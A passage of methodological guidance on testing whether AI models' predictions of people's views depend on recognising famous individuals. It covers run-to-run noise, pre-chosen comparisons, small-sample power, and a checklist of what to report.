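The model's randomness also adds some noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Researchers can average several answers to each question, but should still count Hale as one person.

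Researchers should also decide which comparisons matter before they see all the results. Wang and Song chose their main hypotheses using 300 people and tested them on the other 695. In the first group, giving a job applicant a famous name raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating of the applicant's leadership by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. In the second group, the increase was 0.15 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

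### What a small study can support

A study with 15 people in each group could still detect the largest effects in the example. If accuracy varies between people by the same 15 points, the 20-point gap between 84% and 64% has a 95% interval of about 9 to 31 points, which is enough to conclude that the senators' score is a poor guide to how well the model would predict the preferences of people like the legislators. The name's effect on the senators, 80 − 58 = 22 points, would also be clear, because each senator serves as their own comparison.

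The same study couldn't establish that evidence helps more with senators than with legislators, since the interval for that difference would run from about −5 to 17 points. It also couldn't determine how much of the difference came from re-identification. A result near zero would also be inconclusive, because it would be compatible with a difference of about 11 points in either direction.

A study can draw some conclusions from just one person. If a model can date Hale's speech about phone records from his name and the topic alone, it could use recall in any test that includes his view on phone records. This doesn't show how often recall affects the overall score.

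### What to report

Readers need the following information to judge how much of a score could come from recall:

- **All four prompts.** Give the accuracy for each group under each prompt, with refusals listed separately. Include the number of people and a standard error calculated across people.
- **Recognition rate.** Say how often the model identified people from the evidence, before and after any rewriting, and how often it claimed to recognize invented people.
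- **Training cutoff and search access.** Give the cutoff and say where the date comes from. Kreutner and colleagues relied on the developer's date for Llama 3, which they could not verify, and found no official date for Qwen2.5. Search can reveal answers even when the cutoff is right. When Lu and Setiawan let a model read pages published after the claims it was checking, its accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%. Part of that rise came from claims for which they had found no earlier evidence. Where earlier evidence existed, the gain was 3.1 points.
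- **Source of the labels.** Say whether they come from the person, a public record or another model. If another model chose them, report how often human judges agreed.
- **Results by fame.** Report famous and obscure people separately, and divide the famous ones by whether the model recognized them. Do this for each model, since two models may recognize different people.
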